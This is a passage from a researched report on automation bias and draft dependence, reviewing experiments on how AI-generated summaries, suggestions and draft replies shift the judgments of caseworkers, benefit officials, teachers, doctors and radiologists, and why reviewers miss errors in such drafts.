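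Caseworkers also miss facts when they work without a model. Tuckett's inspectors examined 102 case files, most of them from before the tools' rollout, and found that some interviewers failed to explore important facts and some decisions recorded or assessed them poorly. Someone reading 50 pages at the end of a long day might miss question 68 as well. A good summary might help, and the lawyers accept that reducing the mental load could make relevant facts easier to spot. They want the Home Office to judge the tools by whether they pick out the facts that matter to a claim. The department could then compare how many such facts caseworkers miss with and without a summary.

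English law requires the decision-maker to take everything relevant into account. In the lawyers' view, the caseworker must consider each relevant fact herself, even if a tool has already processed it. From what they know of the tools, the lawyers think caseworkers still use their own judgment, and they don't accuse them of handing their decisions over to a machine. Pask certainly used hers, since nobody proposed an outcome to her and she applied the test correctly to the facts she had. Her decision would still be open to challenge, because choosing which facts matter is part of deciding an asylum claim, and the model had done some of that before she began.

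Selim is most likely to notice what is missing from the summary. He can get the transcript and recording of his interview, but the Home Office doesn't show claimants the summary or tell them that it exists. In a freedom of information reply, it said this was because the summary is an additional aid and the caseworker still has to review the full transcript. The lawyers argue that fairness requires the Home Office to tell claimants about the tool and give them its output. Outside researchers can't see much either. The Home Office has withheld the tool's instructions, and in ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) the information commissioner allowed it to withhold requested information about the pilot evaluation too. The department has promised to publish updated evaluations, and the chief inspector has asked the Open Rights Group for more information while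 deciding what to inspect next year.

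## How a proposed answer shifts the reviewer's own

The summary of Selim's interview left Gwen Pask to work out the outcome herself. Joan Haddow's draft includes an outcome, so she opens Pruett's file with an answer already in mind. Researchers often study this by showing people a proposed answer and then asking for their own. In most of these experiments, people's answers move towards the proposed one. It is less clear why they move, and an agency needs to know because a remedy for one cause may do nothing about another.

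### Three explanations

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the first number they see and adjust too little. Suppose Pruett also has to repay an old overpayment, and Haddow must set the weekly amount. The draft proposes $60. She thinks this is too much for a man with two children, so she tries $55, then $50, and stops there because it's the first figure that seems fair. If the draft had proposed $20, she would have moved up and might have stopped at $30. She could defend either $50 or $30, but she ends up with whichever is nearer to the draft's figure.

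Insufficient adjustment makes sense for amounts, dates and scores, but an appeal is either allowed or refused, with no value in between. Selective search can explain yes-or-no outcomes too. After reading in the draft that Pruett never raised the schedule change, Haddow checks the file and first notices whatever fits. She finds the garbled line in the transcript, then the supervisor's testimony. Both seem to confirm the draft, so she stops before reaching the photograph. If the draft had said that he did raise it, she would have looked for proof of that and found the text message.

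Haddow might also follow the draft simply because drafts are usually right, which is the reasonable trust that Collins defends.

Experiments can partly separate anchoring from trust. Someone who follows a draft only because they trust its source should ignore a random number. In a 2006 experiment by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, legal professionals rolled a pair of dice, which the researchers had loaded, before sentencing a shoplifter. Those who rolled a low number gave about five months on average, and those who rolled a high number gave about eight. Trust cannot explain that difference, and legal training did not prevent it. But the drafts agencies give their staff aren't random, so the experiment doesn't show how much of a good draft's influence comes from anchoring and how much from trust.

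If people follow a source because they trust it, and their trust is well founded, they should also follow an accurate source more than an inaccurate one. A recent experiment tested this with caseworkers.

### Caseworkers with good and bad suggestions

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), or food stamps, helps low-income Americans buy food. For *LLMs in social services* (2026), Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues tested 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits, who help people apply for benefits but do not decide claims. Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about SNAP, such as whether a client on disability benefits can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The researchers took the topics from mistakes that agency staff had made in real cases. They asked the caseworkers not to use Google, chatbots or other outside help.

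A control group of 31 caseworkers saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw a short suggested answer to each question, with reasons, which appeared on the screen as if a chatbot were typing it. The researchers had prepared every suggestion in advance. They had GPT-4o and a smaller version of it write the answers, then worked with food-stamp experts to pick the most helpful correct one and, for some questions, the most plausible wrong one. This let them set the accuracy of each caseworker's suggestions at one of ten levels between 53% and 100%.

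Caseworkers without suggestions got 49% of the questions right. Those with a chatbot that was 53% to 73% accurate got 57%, those with one that was 80% to 93% accurate got 73%, and those with one that was at least 96% accurate got 76%. Suggestions therefore helped at every level of accuracy. Copying every suggestion would have averaged about 63%, 87% and 98% in the three groups, weighted by how many caseworkers had each chatbot. The gap between copying and the caseworkers' actual scores is small in the first group and may be due to chance. In the other two groups, caseworkers' own judgment clearly lowered their scores.

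To compare right and wrong suggestions, Gosciak and colleagues looked at the 35 questions for which some caseworkers saw a wrong one.

| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% |
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 19% |

On easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy from 75% to 30%. The researchers describe this as a fall of about two-thirds, but it is 60%. Most of the caseworkers who would have got the question right on their own got it wrong after seeing the suggestion. There were only four easy questions, and the researchers classed them as easy because the control group had done well on them. Some of that success may have been luck, in which case the true fall is a little smaller.

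The table also shows how accurate a chatbot must be to help. On easy questions, a correct suggestion adds about 10 percentage points and a wrong one takes away about 45. Suggestions therefore help on average only if 10*p* is greater than 45(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share that are correct, so *p* must be above roughly 81%. On hard questions the gain is about 45 points and the loss about 9, so a chatbot that is right more than 17% of the time would help. This assumes that people follow good and bad chatbots equally readily, as they did here. Experienced officials know the answer in most of their cases, so they are probably closer to the top row and need much better drafts than newcomers do to improve their decisions.

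Caseworkers also rejected correct suggestions. When every suggestion was correct, they still got only 65% of hard questions right, compared with 22% without help. They saw the right answer and chose another about a third of the time. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau" and expect unused correct suggestions to become a much larger problem than wrong ones as chatbots improve.

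The same people could make both mistakes because they were bad at telling a good chatbot from a poor one. Caseworkers' estimates of their chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy (0.04). They reported following about 70% of suggestions, and their measured rate of agreement did not differ significantly between good and bad chatbots. Agreement depended mostly on the caseworker, and those who had agreed more often so far were more likely to agree with the next suggestion.

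This partly supports the trust explanation. Caseworkers who thought their chatbot was more accurate scored higher, because even the least accurate chatbot was about as good as an unaided caseworker, so following it was rarely a bad policy. But their trust was not well founded, because they trusted a chatbot that was right half the time about as much as one that was always right. This turned out well for most of them, since more than half of the group had chatbots that were at least 96% accurate.

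The suggestions also cited no policy documents, so a caseworker who doubted one could only check it against her memory. Haddow has a file, which puts her in a better position than those caseworkers if she has time to read it, and in much the same position if she doesn't. The suggestions made little difference to speed. The median time per question was 37 seconds with them and 38 without.

Agency officials might do better, as they have more training and handle fewer programmes. The caseworkers said only about half of the questions resembled their daily work, and 37% failed an attention check. Because the researchers set the chatbots' accuracy themselves, the results are still relevant to better models. A model from late 2026 would probably perform like the best chatbots in the experiment. It would mislead people less often, but the experiment gives no evidence that they would be better at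 catching its remaining mistakes.

### The same case with a different answer

The food-stamp experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones. An experiment on criminal risk scores came closer to measuring draft dependence, because it changed the proposed answer while keeping the case the same. Some American courts use software called COMPAS to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Online workers read short profiles of 40 real defendants in Florida, listing their age, race, charge and criminal record, and scored each defendant's risk themselves. One group saw COMPAS scores that had been lowered by three points, and the other saw scores that had been raised by three, within the limits of the scale.

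The first group gave the defendants an average score of 3.88, and the second gave the same defendants 5.96. The displayed scores differed by at most six points, so participants' own scores moved at least a third as far. Neither group knew that the displayed scores had been altered, so both had some reason to trust them. The result therefore fits both trust in the displayed scores and insufficient adjustment away from them. In their comments, some participants said they started from the COMPAS score, while others said they used it to check their own view.

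In an earlier round, 225 workers predicted whether the same defendants would reoffend. Those who saw the real COMPAS score were right 51% of the time, and those who saw no score 54%, a difference that could easily be chance. The software alone was right 65% of the time, so workers who trusted it fully would have matched that figure. A proposed answer can therefore shift people's judgments without improving their accuracy, even when its source is more accurate than they are.

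Hiring is closer to a benefit appeal because it ends in a choice. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) gave 528 online participants in the United States four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Four candidates were about equally qualified, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unqualified. Anyone who rejected the fifth had to pick two people from one group and one from the other.

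Without recommendations, participants selecting candidates for high-status jobs chose two White candidates 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when a simulated AI system recommended both White candidates, and fell to 9% when it recommended both candidates from the other group. Draft dependence was therefore about 0.81, meaning the recommendation almost entirely determined the choice. When the simulated system favoured one group less strongly, participants' choices closely matched its preferences.

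This doesn't show that people would follow a recommendation against good evidence, because the researchers deliberately made the four candidates equally good. A person who can't decide between two good candidates may sensibly let a recommendation break the tie. Participants were also not professional recruiters. Still, trust doesn't fully explain the result. Participants who rated the recommendations as poor were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates for high-status jobs when the system recommended only the non-White candidates. If they thought the advice was bad, they had no reason to use it even as a tie-breaker, but they gave these ratings after the task and may not have held that view while choosing.

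In legal work, two answers are often equally defensible. Nothing in Pruett's file settles whether a move to nights is a "substantial" change, and Haddow could defend either answer. If the drafts are slightly too strict on this point, she can reasonably follow each one and her decisions over a year can end up just as strict, even though a check of any single decision would find nothing wrong.

### A machine's answer or a colleague's

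Officials also sign drafts by junior colleagues. To test whether a machine's answer influences reviewers more than a colleague's, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 teachers in Greece one student's exercise each, with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The researchers attributed the grade either to a colleague or to an AI grader. A list marked each of the student's five answers as right or wrong. The proposed grade was either too harsh, for a student who deserved 8, or too lenient, for one who deserved 2. The teachers then gave their own grade.

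When the proposed grade was too harsh, teachers' own grades were on average 1.38 points from the fair one if they thought the proposal came from a colleague, and 1.58 points if they thought it came from an AI system. Goulas and colleagues put the difference at 22% after adjusting for teachers' backgrounds, while the unadjusted averages differ by about 14%. Grades that were too lenient were harder to correct. Teachers ended up 1.93 points from the fair grade when they thought the proposal came from a colleague and 1.81 when they thought it came from the AI, which is not a significant difference.

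The label matters less than the error that remained under both labels. The proposed grade was three points off, and although the list made the fair grade easy to work out, roughly half or more of that error remained in every version. We can't tell how much of this was anchoring, because no group graded the exercise without a proposed grade, and some teachers may have had their own ideas about what the answers were worth.

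Goulas and colleagues think that teachers accepted the AI's harsh grades mainly because they saw it as competent. The evidence for this is weak. The researchers asked about competence only after the teachers had graded, and on average the teachers rated the AI as less competent than the human colleague, even in the harsh version.

Other experiments have found no extra deference to machines, and people often cite them against the idea of a general automation bias. Participants had to judge a teacher's performance and saw a prediction that contradicted other evidence. Those told that the prediction came from an algorithm followed it no more readily than those told it came from a human expert. A later experiment with Dutch civil servants had the same result.

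This is evidence that people don't defer to machines more than to human experts, but it doesn't rule out automation bias, because they could defer too easily to both. If an agency replaces junior clerks' drafts with a model's, its reviewers may defer just as easily as before, and that may still be too easily.

In one of these experiments, participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference. Selective search would produce this result, since the advice matched what people already expected. The same pattern did not appear in the experiment with civil servants, which took place soon after a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in Dutch childcare benefits. The scandal may have made officials wary.

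*'Just like I thought'* reports that Dutch police officers behaved similarly with a mock crime-prediction system, trusting and following its recommendations when these matched their own professional intuition. That should limit the harm from a bad draft, because an official with a firm view of the case can resist it. But it also makes a good draft less likely to correct an official who is wrong. If Haddow already suspects that people who quit over childcare are making excuses, a draft that allows Pruett's appeal will get a much closer reading than one that refuses it.

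Advice sometimes has no clear effect. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much to donate after a written discussion with a language model, a written discussion with another person, or no discussion. Average donations were £25.80, £28.30 and £30.40 respectively, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The data do not rule out an effect of the model's advice, since they were only 2.4 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. How much to give also depends on personal values, which people may hold more firmly than an opinion about a stranger's eligibility.

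### Bare answers and written drafts

Most of these experiments tested something much smaller than Haddow's draft.

| Experiment | Proposed answer | What people could check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal risk scores | A number and a risk level | A short profile of the defendant |
| Hiring | Which candidates to interview | Five résumés, for four minutes |
| Grading | A grade | The exercise and a list of right and wrong answers |
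| Teacher performance | A prediction | Other evidence, which contradicted it |
| Food stamps | A short written answer with reasons | Their own knowledge |

A risk score or a grade resembles a recommendation such as "uphold refusal". The food-stamp suggestions were closer to a draft because they gave reasons, but each covered only one question. None of these experiments gave an official a full case file and a complete decision to sign, though some studies of doctors reviewing machine-written drafts come closer.

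Reasons could make a wrong answer easier to catch, because they give Haddow a specific claim to check, such as whether Pruett raised the schedule change. *Confirmation bias* (2025) provides some evidence for this. In its experiment, people answered a question, saw the answer of a 2023 OpenAI model and could then change their own. Some also saw the model's arguments. When the model was wrong, those who saw its arguments were right more often than those who saw only its answer. However, the researchers had not planned this comparison, and they found no overall benefit to accuracy. Participants also moved towards the model's answer even though they had already committed to a first guess.

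Other results are less encouraging. Explanations made no difference to the Dutch police officers' trust, and the wrong food-stamp suggestions misled most of the people who would otherwise have been right, even though they came with reasons. Reasons probably help only when the reader has something to check them against and takes the time to check. They may do harm if they lead her to the wrong part of the file. The sentence about the schedule change could lead Haddow to the photograph, but it could just as easily lead her to the garbled line in the transcript, which agrees with that sentence.

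A wrong outcome in a draft will probably pull a reviewer towards it, since this happened with both bare scores and written answers, and among both caseworkers and online volunteers. The size of the pull is much harder to infer from these studies. The hiring figures come from cases with no right answer, and the food-stamp figures come from people who had nothing to consult. In Pruett's appeal, the disputed fact has a right answer, and the proof is in the file. The grading experiment is the closest match in this respect, because its teachers had the correct answer in front of them and could have worked it out in seconds. On average, they still corrected only about half of the harsh error.

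## Why clinicians miss errors in drafts they have read

Medicine is a closer comparison, because some doctors already sign text that a model wrote. In many American hospitals, patients send questions through an online portal and software drafts a reply, which a doctor can send, edit or discard. Some radiologists also start their reports from a model's draft. Like Haddow, these doctors are responsible for what they sign, and they usually have the evidence in front of them.

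### What checking a draft involves

Suppose a mother writes that her son has been vomiting since yesterday, can't stop drinking water and is breathing fast. The draft reply says that stomach bugs usually pass within a few days and recommends rest and small sips of water. To check it, the doctor has to compare each sentence with the mother's message. She may find nothing wrong, because every sentence is true of stomach bugs. But the boy could have diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that needs emergency treatment. She will notice that the draft leaves this out only if she works out for herself what might be wrong with him, which is most of the work of writing a reply.

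Doctors describe writing an answer and editing a draft differently. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, asked nine eye surgeons in India to answer common questions about cataract surgery, sometimes from scratch and sometimes by editing a draft from GPT-4o. One surgeon said that when she wrote her own answers she kept wondering, "Am I forgetting something?" Another described the drafts as "a maze of information" in which he had to decide what to add and what to delete. When the surgeons edited drafts directly, they made 39 deletions and 14 additions. But the drafts were several times longer than the surgeons' own answers, so there was more to cut and perhaps less to add.

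Drafts can also repeatedly leave out the same kind of thing. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) compares models' drafts with replies by clinicians at a rural American hospital system. The clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while three small models without special adaptation did so in 2%. The same models offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, against 34% for the clinicians. In an example from Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The draft suggested a change of diet, which a doctor replaced with a question about whether she might be pregnant. A reviewer who checks only whether an answer is correct may not notice that it is too early to give one. Haddow has the same problem if the right next step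 is to ask Pruett for a clearer copy of his photograph.

### Planted errors in patient messages

In an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area edited drafted replies to 18 patient messages and "sent" them. Four of the drafts contained serious errors. One treated a child's ketoacidosis as a stomach bug, another missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, a third gave outdated advice on Covid vaccines, and the fourth got the name of a medicine wrong.

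PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. At least 13 of the 20 missed each error, and only one caught all four. Five doctors flagged the ketoacidosis case, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Given the average, the doctors must have missed the other errors, including a wrong drug name, almost as often as this medical emergency. They overlooked not only omissions, which are hard to notice, but also mistakes written in the drafts.

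Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth of the doctors must have edited each faulty draft and left the error in. The hurried caseworker does the same when she softens a refusal but keeps its false finding. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts, and 75% said the drafts were safe to use.

The experiment was small, all the doctors came from one hospital system, and the patients were fictitious. Some of the doctors might have been more careful with a real child. All 20 doctors saw drafts, so nobody knows how many would have missed the ketoacidosis without one.

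Sharma and colleagues did make that comparison, and the edited drafts did better. Other surgeons, who didn't know how each answer had been written, rated the edited drafts as more accurate and more complete than answers written from scratch. They rated 7 of the 144 edited drafts as harmful, compared with 14 of the 144 answers written from scratch. So a reviewer can miss errors in drafts and still send out fewer errors than if she wrote the answers herself.

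The surgeons edited only 34 of those 144 drafts, and they didn't always change what they disagreed with. In one draft, the advice to patients was to wait a week after surgery before washing their hair. A surgeon who would have said two weeks left the advice unchanged because it was "not completely wrong". He had read the draft and noticed the difference, so a prompt to read more carefully would not have helped.

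Drafts also affect what doctors say when they do edit. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, an American hospital group, had six cancer doctors reply to invented patient questions and later edit GPT-4's drafts. The doctors thought 58% of the drafts could go out unedited and 7.1% would put the patient at risk if sent that way, most often because the draft did not tell the patient to get help urgently. The edited replies were closer in length and content to the drafts than to the replies the doctors had written themselves. This comparison nearly measures how much the doctors depended on the drafts, but we can't tell from it whether they were wrong to keep so much. Much of what they kept was background information for patients, which they may have welcomed but been too busy to write.

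### Radiologists and draft reports

A radiologist has to look at the scan even when there is a draft, which may make errors in the draft easier to catch. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) tested one qualified radiologist and two trainees on 20 chest CT scans. GPT-4 produced the drafts from existing reports, and the researchers had it add one to three errors to half of them. With drafts, the median time per report fell from 573 seconds to 435. An independent radiologist found an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors per report written with a draft and 0.38 per report written without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

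This is better than Biro's result, but it is based on 59 reports. The readers wrote the comparison reports by editing a standard template that describes every organ as normal, so a careless reader could leave a false statement in those too. Four of the seven authors work part-time for a radiology AI company, and one of them co-founded it.

*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, by Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, compared 11,980 X-ray reports that radiologists at Northwestern's hospitals wrote for real patients using drafts with the same number written earlier without them. Reports took 160 seconds on average with a draft and 189 without. Other radiologists reviewed 800 of the reports without knowing which had started as drafts, and found no difference in accuracy. Corrections were later issued for 17 of the drafted reports and 16 of the earlier ones. When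 radiologists used a draft for a chest report, their edits typically amounted to about a third of its words.

The review of 800 reports is the strongest part of this evidence. The corrections are weaker evidence, because radiologists can only correct a mistake that somebody has noticed. We also don't know what share of the errors in the drafts were caught, because nobody planted errors or counted how many the drafts contained. The radiologists weren't randomly assigned to use drafts, and the drafted group included only reports where the radiologist had chosen to use the draft.

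Newer drafts contain fewer errors. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), radiologists found mistaken sentences in 12.3% of a model's reports and in 11.0% of reports by radiologists. If drafts are that good, a radiologist who signed them unread would do about as well as one who wrote every report alone. Review is then worthwhile only if it removes some of the remaining errors.

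### Cancers that the software missed

Some radiologists use software that marks suspicious areas on a scan but writes no text. It is a useful comparison with model-written drafts because researchers can track where a reader looks. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked ten British breast-screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, to read 60 mammograms on their own and then, six weeks later, with the software. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the software had missed. The median share of these cancers that readers caught fell from 71% without the software to 39% with it.

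Eye-tracking cameras recorded how often the readers' eyes came to rest on the image. On the missed cancers this happened 0.44 times a second with the software and 0.47 times without it. The researchers, whom Hall (2026) quotes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, take this as a sign that readers searched less when the software failed to mark the right area. It probably isn't the whole explanation, since a 6% drop in fixations seems too small to account for losing nearly half of the detections. Readers may have looked at many of the same spots and thought less of them because they carried no mark. (AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* says that each fixation on these cancers was shorter too, but the researchers' own abstract reports this for the false alarms.)

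On the 14 healthy cases where the software raised a false alarm, readers correctly cleared 39% with the software, up from 21% without it. But readers may have become less willing to call women back in the second round, which would explain both the additional missed cancers and the drop in false alarms. The experiment can't rule this out because everyone read without the software first. The software also failed far more often on these cases than it would in a clinic, and the readers had little experience using it.

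The fall is nevertheless in line with an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggested rating. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. Experience helped a good deal, but even the very experienced radiologists got about half of their ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

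Other screening studies are more encouraging. In an eye-tracking study published by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025), AI support helped radiologists find more cancers by directing their attention to suspicious areas. The same habit of looking at the areas the software marks could explain both results, since it helps radiologists find marked cancers but makes them more likely to miss unmarked ones. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that the odds of a second reader correcting a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from AI as when it came from a person. Final accuracy was still lower with AI as the first reader (80.8% against 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms.

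### Many drafts go unused

Hospital staff leave most model-drafted replies to patients unused. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found usage rates of 12%, 17.5% and 20% in three live trials. In the trial with 17.5% usage, doctors sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. If that is a share of all drafts, doctors sent about 15% of the drafts they used almost as the model wrote them. In another live trial, doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading and saved no time replying. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covered 35 studies of drafted replies and also found that adoption was low in live use and that nearly every draft needed edits.

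In the Dartmouth research, Seegmiller and colleagues estimated how much clinicians would have to edit AI drafts by comparing the drafts with replies that clinicians had written. The best models would have reduced editing by 25% to 26%. Dartmouth describes the research as an analysis of 146,000 conversations on a portal that uses AI to draft replies, but Seegmiller and colleagues report that about 144,000 of those conversations served as training data and that the hospital system had not used their models on live messages.

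Using another clinician's reply as the draft would have reduced it by only 24%. Competent clinicians evidently write very different replies to the same message. Much of the editing in live use may therefore reflect personal preference. Doctors can also check a draft thoroughly and change very little. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three doctors changed only about 8% of the content of 24 drafts. They saved no time, because they still had to verify everything.

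### How low use and missed errors fit together

Doctors who ignore most drafts can still miss most of the errors in the drafts they use. A doctor can tell at a glance that a draft is too long or answers the wrong question, but not that it has overlooked ketoacidosis, so she keeps the drafts that look right. The doctors in Biro's experiment had to edit every draft, so it mostly tested what happens after a doctor has decided to use one.

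Low use does limit the harm. Suppose patients send 1,000 messages and 7% of the draft replies are dangerous, roughly the Mass General Brigham figure. Doctors use 20% of the drafts and miss two-thirds of the dangerous ones among them, as in Biro's experiment. Then suppose a better model halves the share of dangerous drafts, and doctors come to use 80% of the drafts.

| | Weaker drafts, 20% used | Better drafts, 80% used |
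|---|---|---|
| Drafts used | 200 | 800 |
| Dangerous drafts among them | 14 | 28 |
| Dangerous replies sent | 9 | 19 |

Twice as many dangerous replies go out, even though each draft is half as likely to be dangerous. Unless doctors catch a larger share of the dangerous drafts, the number sent will rise if the error rate falls by a smaller factor than use rises. This calculation uses figures from different studies and assumes that doctors discard safe and dangerous drafts equally often. It also leaves out errors in the replies doctors write themselves. Drafts would replace some of those replies, so patients might still be better off overall.

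Clinicians will probably use model-written drafts more as the models improve. The live trials that Hu and colleagues reviewed relied on GPT-4. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 messages without knowing their source. Drafts from Epic, a large supplier of medical records software, averaged 2.95 out of 5 for quality, while systems built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 4.27 and 4.39. The clinicians also expected to edit the GPT-4.1 and Gemini drafts much less. Both models date from 2025, and today's are stronger.

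### From patient messages to benefit files

The catch rates don't transfer to a benefits agency because they come from small groups of doctors and from errors that researchers picked. But the task is similar, and nothing in these studies suggests that professional experience would be enough to protect Haddow.

The caseworker may also have less freedom to ignore drafts than the doctors in the live trials had. If her agency puts a draft in every file and plans its staffing around the time this saves, her position is much like that of Biro's doctors.

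Haddow's record is also much longer. The real patient messages in Seegmiller's test sets averaged about 70 to 80 words, while the transcript of Pruett's hearing runs to 31 pages. A doctor can recognise ketoacidosis from a few lines because she learned the signs in training, but Haddow can learn that Pruett sent his supervisor a text message only by finding it in the file.

Haddow is better placed than Biro's doctors in one respect, because she hears the witnesses before the draft exists, whereas they had a message and a drafted reply to deal with together. If Pruett said at the hearing that he had asked to go back to day shifts, she may remember it when she reads in the draft that he didn't. That helps only with what people said aloud, not with exhibits such as the photograph.

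## Why fluent and usually correct drafts get less scrutiny

The draft on Haddow's screen reads well and is probably right, and either quality could lead her to check it less. A newer model usually improves both at once, so their effects are easy to confuse. But a good record is some evidence that the next draft is likely to be right, while Haddow can't judge from smooth writing whether Pruett asked for his day shifts back.

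### Text that reads easily

Processing fluency is the ease with which someone takes in information, and people use it as a cue to truth. In a 1999 experiment by Reber and Schwarz, participants read statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to see against the background. They were more likely to judge the easily seen statements true, although colour had no bearing on whether they were. Repeating a statement also makes people more likely to believe it.

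This habit works reasonably well when good writing takes effort, because a clear text then suggests that somebody spent time on it. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in research papers written without a model: those with more complex prose were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference. The pattern reversed among papers that showed signs of a model's help. Their measure counts long words and long sentences, so it captures polish rather than ease of reading, and their software can only estimate who used a model.

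Job applications have changed in much the same way. In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Galdin and Silbert report that before language models, workers on an online platform who put more effort into an application wrote better ones. Among applications written with the platform's AI tool, those that took more effort were slightly worse, and even the low-effort ones were better on average than the earlier applications.

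*Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether readers can tell true text from false when both are well written. In the study, 81 people read short academic summaries about silk, matcha and quantum computing. Some were accurate, and others contained inventions such as a "Hua Dynasty" in ancient China. With no label or other help, readers rated the false summaries 6.28 out of 10 for truth and the accurate ones 5.78, a difference that could easily be chance. One participant explained that the texts "sound believable and well written".

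These readers couldn't spot fluent fabrications, but the experiment doesn't show that fluency was the reason, because nobody read a clumsy version. The readers were not experts and had no sources to consult. The unlabelled true summaries were all about quantum computing, while the false ones were about silk and matcha, so the topic may have affected the ratings.

Visible faults do seem to help. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult questions with a model's answers in front of them. They relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. Pruett's letter has no such contradiction. But smooth writing can't be the only reason people let errors through, because some people pass over obvious faults too. According to *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025),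 professional journalists filmed AI-written scripts without removing phrases the model had made up.

### Persuasive reasons and expert readers

The reasons given in a draft can also persuade its reader. Researchers at Seoul National University Hospital asked ten readers to diagnose 100 chest cases from scans, with suggestions from one of two models. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that GPT-5 was right in 76% of cases using radiologists' written descriptions of the scans, while the older GPT-4o was right in 27% using the images. Both models explained their suggestions, and the researchers rated the quality of each explanation.

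Better explanations made readers less likely to reject a correct diagnosis, but they also multiplied the odds of accepting a wrong one by 1.71. A reader who would otherwise accept 40% of wrong diagnoses would accept about 53%. In one case, the model misdiagnosed a tumour of the lung's lining as a different cancer and gave a persuasive explanation, which the researchers scored 4 out of 5. Four of the five readers accepted the diagnosis.

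Expertise had the opposite effect, multiplying the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by 0.54, which would lower the same reader's chance from 40% to about 26%. Readers who were more confident in their own judgment also accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Readers handled the model's suggestions better overall when the model's confidence was high, though this mattered less for experts.

These results come from only ten readers. *Expertise is what separates help from trap*, a blog post by the imaging company RT Medical, says that the cases came from a teaching collection and that the readers chose from a list of possible diagnoses. A highly rated explanation may also contain better evidence, so style may not account for all of its effect.

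Haddow's expertise in unemployment law should help her if the draft applies the wrong statute, even with a good argument for it. Her expertise helps much less with the finding about the schedule change, because she couldn't tell from legal training that the software mistranscribed "I did ask her".

A larger experiment found that explanations can help experts. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested 101 American radiologists on 20 cases. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without a model. They followed its wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time, roughly as often as radiologists who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Radiologists who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, followed a wrong first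 choice at least 63% of the time.

The step-by-step model was wrong in only four of the 20 cases, so the 30% figure is rough. It is still compatible with the Seoul result, since showing the steps can give an expert something to check, but more convincing steps can also make a wrong answer harder to reject.

### When errors are rare

A good record makes a model more persuasive too. In an experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants were more likely to take a model's side in a disagreement if the model had been helpful earlier. Earlier help from a human adviser made no such difference.

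A good record also means that a reviewer seldom finds an error. Psychologists have studied how this affects people who search luggage for weapons or scans for tumours. Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target that appeared in either 50% or 1% of them. People missed 7% of the targets when they were common and 30% when they were rare, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare.

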